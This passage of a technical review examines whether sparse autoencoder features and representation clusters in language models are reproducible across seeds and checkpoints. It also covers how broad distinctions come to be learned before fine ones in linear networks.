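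The largest body of evidence comes from studies of sparse autoencoders. These studies usually use a single trained language model and change only the autoencoder's seed, so they test whether the features are reliable, but not whether another language model would have learned the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M activations from the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order. They matched the features of the two autoencoders twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

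Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Chance matches explain little of this overlap, since the best match for a random direction among 32,000 others in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15. (Strong anisotropy would raise that figure.)

The results for nine seeds suggest that features differ greatly in how often they recur. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight other runs, but about 35% were. Many of the features that did not recur still had convincing explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not reappear in another run.

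### Disagreement about how unstable features are

Earlier results had suggested more stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the data samples. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller autoencoders and a different activation function, and they found less overlap in larger autoencoders and more after longer training.

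In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They matched decoder directions from autoencoders with 16,384 features, also trained on Pythia-160M, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest.

Average cosine and overlap are different measures, so the results of 0.80 and 42% conflict less than they seem to. Song's autoencoders also had half as many features and used activations from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to a typical value.

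They also tested the method on simulated data with known features, including one simulation with 16 true features in 8 dimensions. There, an autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of active features (TopK) matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the standard autoencoder did little better than chance.

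In another simulation, the autoencoder had 160 features for 80 true ones. Every true feature had a good match, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. With spare features, each run can represent the same true feature in several ways, so low agreement between runs does not prove that the features are wrong.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 activations, changing only the initial weights. For each feature, they estimated the probability that another run would contain a match, defined as a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This probability averaged about 0.75. Around 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Even extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable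 share only to about 8%.

The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still harmed the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing the stable ones did.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing the same part of activation space. If activations fill a plane, one run may learn features pointing north and east, and another may learn features pointing northeast and northwest. No feature from one run closely matches a feature from the other, but both pairs cover the same plane. In a simulation with 20 true features in a plane and 80 elsewhere, the 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

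For GPT-2, the evidence is less direct. The directions of the unstable features from one run also described those from other runs well. But these features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones, so they were hardly confined to a small region. All the runs used the same anisotropic activations, which could make their features favour the same directions. Random features with the same covariance as the activations would be a suitable baseline.

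The studies also disagree about which autoencoders are more stable. Song's team found TopK autoencoders more stable than standard ones, while two other groups, Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov's team, found the opposite. In Gerasimov's comparison, standard autoencoders were more stable but reproduced less of the variance in the activations. Song's standard autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered their average stability. Papers that report stability should therefore also state the architecture, size and matching rule.

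Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. The share of features with a strict match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with much less data, so two autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well but share few features. The 29% should be compared with the share of features that would match between two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, since that is the natural ceiling.

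They also prove that runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features if there is only one best set of features and training finds it. The reasoning is the same as in the stability theorem for clusters, and it has the same limitation, because a unique best solution need not correspond to anything the language model uses.

If a researcher compares clusters only on matched features, the 58% without a match drop out, and the remaining features are the most stable ones. Reporting the matched share with the ARI shows how many features were left out. Researchers can also compare which texts activate each cluster, since the texts are the same in every run. The lobes of code and prose features that Li and colleagues found could recur by this measure even if most individual features did not.

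### Why different networks agree

To test whether a language model would learn the same clusters again, researchers need models trained from scratch with different seeds. *MultiBERTs* (Sellam and colleagues, 2022) provides 25 such versions of BERT. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs for each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seeds change both the initial weights and how the training texts are grouped into batches.

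The number of runs limits how stable a cluster can be shown to be. If a cluster appears in all n runs, the 95% lower bound on the share of such runs that would contain it is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 22% for two runs, 74% for ten and 89% for 25. Comparing ten runs in pairs gives 45 comparisons, but these are not 45 independent repetitions, because each run is in nine of the pairs.

Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the ten training runs of their largest model as outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher who picked two of these ten runs at random would have a 38% chance of including at least one outlier.

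Runs with similar overall scores can still behave differently. On two sets of science questions, the Pythia models had similar accuracy across seeds, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Likewise, two networks' clusters can match WordNet equally well but contain different mistakes, so researchers should compare the clusters directly with each other.

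Networks trained from different seeds share an architecture and training data, so they may agree on clusters without having learned anything about meaning. The two position groups among the animal names, for example, would appear with every seed. Untrained networks can also agree, because very wide random layers largely preserve the clusters in their inputs, whatever the seed.

Some of the agreement between seeds in the Pythia results may come from shared data. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, when the models were only beginning to give nonrandom answers, and then fell to 0.5. Van der Wal's team cites earlier work showing that language models rely mainly on the frequency of individual words early in training. The models could have agreed because they had all learned the same word frequencies.

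Comparing several kinds of networks helps to separate these explanations.

| Networks compared on the same items | What high agreement rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, different seeds | An accident of one training run | The items, the architecture or the shared training data |
| Untrained, different seeds | An effect of training | The items or the architecture |
| Same architecture, different training texts | A peculiarity of one collection of texts | The items, the architecture or general properties of language |
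| Different architectures, same training texts | A peculiarity of one architecture | The items or the shared training data |

If trained networks agree with an ARI of 0.8 and untrained ones with 0.2, training has made the networks more alike. If both figures are 0.8, the agreement is not evidence of learning. Each trained network also needs its own Gaussian null, because training could stretch every network's activations along the same direction.

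When Gerasimov's team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. The architecture and the autoencoder method alone therefore do not make features recur. Stability is a useful check alongside interpretability scores, which can be high even for random networks, but this experiment tested features and not clusters.

### Checkpoints are not repeated experiments

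Neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run have almost the same weights, so an accidental cluster present at step 100,000 will probably still be there at step 101,000. Finding a cluster at 50 checkpoints in a row is therefore weaker evidence that it is real than 50 independent observations would be.

Agreement between checkpoints also tends to rise late in training because runs such as Pythia's gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks on the activations at each checkpoint they studied, and found that the angle between probes from successive checkpoints fell to around 20° by the end of training. The representations were changing more slowly, which would also happen if they contained no clusters.

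Comparing each checkpoint with the network at initialization is more informative. Each Pythia run includes a checkpoint from before the first training step, which serves as that run's untrained baseline. The probes began to improve on most tasks after about 1,000 steps and had made most of their gains by 10,000, with a similar pattern across seeds. Training therefore made information about grammar and meaning easier to extract, but this is not by itself evidence of clusters.

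Shani and colleagues found that clusters in OLMo-7B came to agree more with human categories during training, but they studied a single run, and another seed could have followed a different path. Ten seeds would give ten independent comparisons between the first and last checkpoints. If a rise and a fall were equally likely by chance, the probability of all ten rising would be 1/1,024.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

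Checkpoints can also show the order in which distinctions appear. Children tend to distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish, a pattern psychologists call progressive differentiation. In 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gave a mathematical account of how the same order can arise in a neural network.

They studied a linear network with one hidden layer that learns to list the properties of items, such as *can fly* or *has roots*. A singular value decomposition breaks the table of items and properties into independent contrasts, each with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are small, the network learns each contrast separately. The strength a that it has learned so far changes at the rate

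da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. At first a is tiny, so learning is slow. It speeds up as a grows and slows down again as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the network has learned half of the contrast at time

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The network learns stronger contrasts sooner. In a balanced tree, the broad contrasts are stronger because they involve more items, so it learns them first.

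But the same order appears without a tree. We can see this by comparing the balanced tree of four items with the four items in a row. Their principal components looked alike at first. The strength of each contrast is the square root of its eigenvalue. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the times in units of τ are as follows.

| Contrast | Tree: strength | Tree: time until half learned | Row: strength | Row: time until half learned |
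|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all items | 1.41 | 2.6 | 1.44 | 2.5 |
| Two items against two | 1.00 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| First finer contrast | 0.71 | 4.6 | 0.73 | 4.5 |
| Second finer contrast | 0.71 | 4.6 | 0.61 | 5.2 |

In both cases, the network learns the broad split before the finer ones. Finding this order across checkpoints supports the theory of learning but doesn't show that the items form a hierarchy. The timing of the finer contrasts is a better clue, because the balanced tree's two appear together, while the row's appear one after the other. In an unbalanced tree, though, the finer contrasts would not appear together.

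The way researchers detect distinctions can also make them appear to be learned in order. In a linear network without a hidden layer, every contrast grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where s is its final strength, so none is learned ahead of the others. But a test that detects a contrast only when its strength reaches 0.5 will find the broad one at 0.7τ and the finer ones in the tree at 1.2τ. Dividing each contrast by its final strength removes this artefact.

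The theory does not cover language models, which are nonlinear and learn from words of very unequal frequency. A language model could learn a common but fine distinction, such as *he* versus *she*, before it learns a broad distinction between rare words.

The recent checkpoint results do not settle whether language models follow this order. Shani's analysis of OLMo used a fixed number of clusters, so it could not separate broad categories from finer ones. The seven tasks van der Wal's team studied cover different kinds of information, from parts of speech to topics, rather than levels of one hierarchy.

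The public Pythia runs would allow a more direct test. For each fork in a WordNet tree, a researcher could measure the distance between the two groups of words at every checkpoint, divide it by its final value, and record when the ratio reaches one half. Matching the forks for word frequency and repeating the measurement over all ten seeds would show whether broad distinctions consistently appear before narrow ones. To tell a tree from a continuum, the researcher would also need to run the same analysis on items that vary along a single scale, such as dates or prices.
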